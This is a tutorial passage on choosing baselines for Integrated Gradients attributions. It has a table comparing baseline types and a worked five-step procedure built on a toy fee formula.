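| Baseline | Neutral score | Absence of signal | Resembles real data | Same region as the input |
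|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image or zeros | Often, for images | Yes, unless zero has a meaning | Rarely | No |
| Maximum-distance image | Needs checking | No | No | No |
| Blurred copy | Depends on the blur | Partly | Partly | Unlikely |
| Uniform noise | Needs checking | Yes | No | No |
| Training samples | Roughly, on average | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Mixtures of input and default | Varies | Partly | Rarely | Rarely |
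| Adversarial example | Can be built in | No | To the eye | Possible |
| Neutral-output inputs | Yes, at least on average | Not necessarily | Yes | Rarely |
| Input from the same region | Rarely | No | Possible | Yes |

No baseline meets all four requirements. A baseline in the same region as the input suits questions about how the model responds near that input, but in large networks even local path integration does not guarantee that the baseline is in that region.

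### A procedure

In the steps below, the earlier function $x_1 + 3x_2 + 2\max(0, x_1 - x_2 - 1)$ is a company's formula for a fee in dollars.

1. State the question as a comparison. A customer with the record $(4, 2)$ pays 12 dollars, the average customer pays 8, and the customer asks why the fee is above average. A question about which figure to change would need no baseline.

2. Choose baselines that represent the other side of the comparison. A record of zeros would explain all 12 dollars, but the customer asked about 4. Suppose that half of the customers who pay 8 dollars have the record $(2, 2)$ and the other half have $(3, 1)$. IG gives $(4, 0)$ from the former and $(3, 1)$ from the latter, which average to $(3.5, 0.5)$. Averaging the records first would be a mistake, because a customer with the record $(2.5, 1.5)$ pays only 7.

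3. Check that the attributions sum to the change in output, or to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}f(X')$ for several baselines. Here they sum to 4, as they should. If they do not, use more steps, and more baselines if the baselines are a random sample.

4. Check whether each path stays in one region, by comparing which units are on at both ends. From $(3, 1)$ the unit is on throughout, but from $(2, 2)$ it switches on halfway. This is no reason to discard $(2, 2)$. It is a warning against using the gradient at the input for large changes. The gradient suggests that lowering $x_1$ from 4 to 2 would save 6 dollars, but the actual saving is 4.

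5. Report how the result changes with the baseline, using only baselines that answer the same question. Here $x_1$ accounts for 3 to 4 of the 4 dollars and $x_2$ for at most 1, so $x_1$ comes first either way. The attributions from zero, $(8, 4)$, do not belong in this range, because they explain why the customer pays anything at all.
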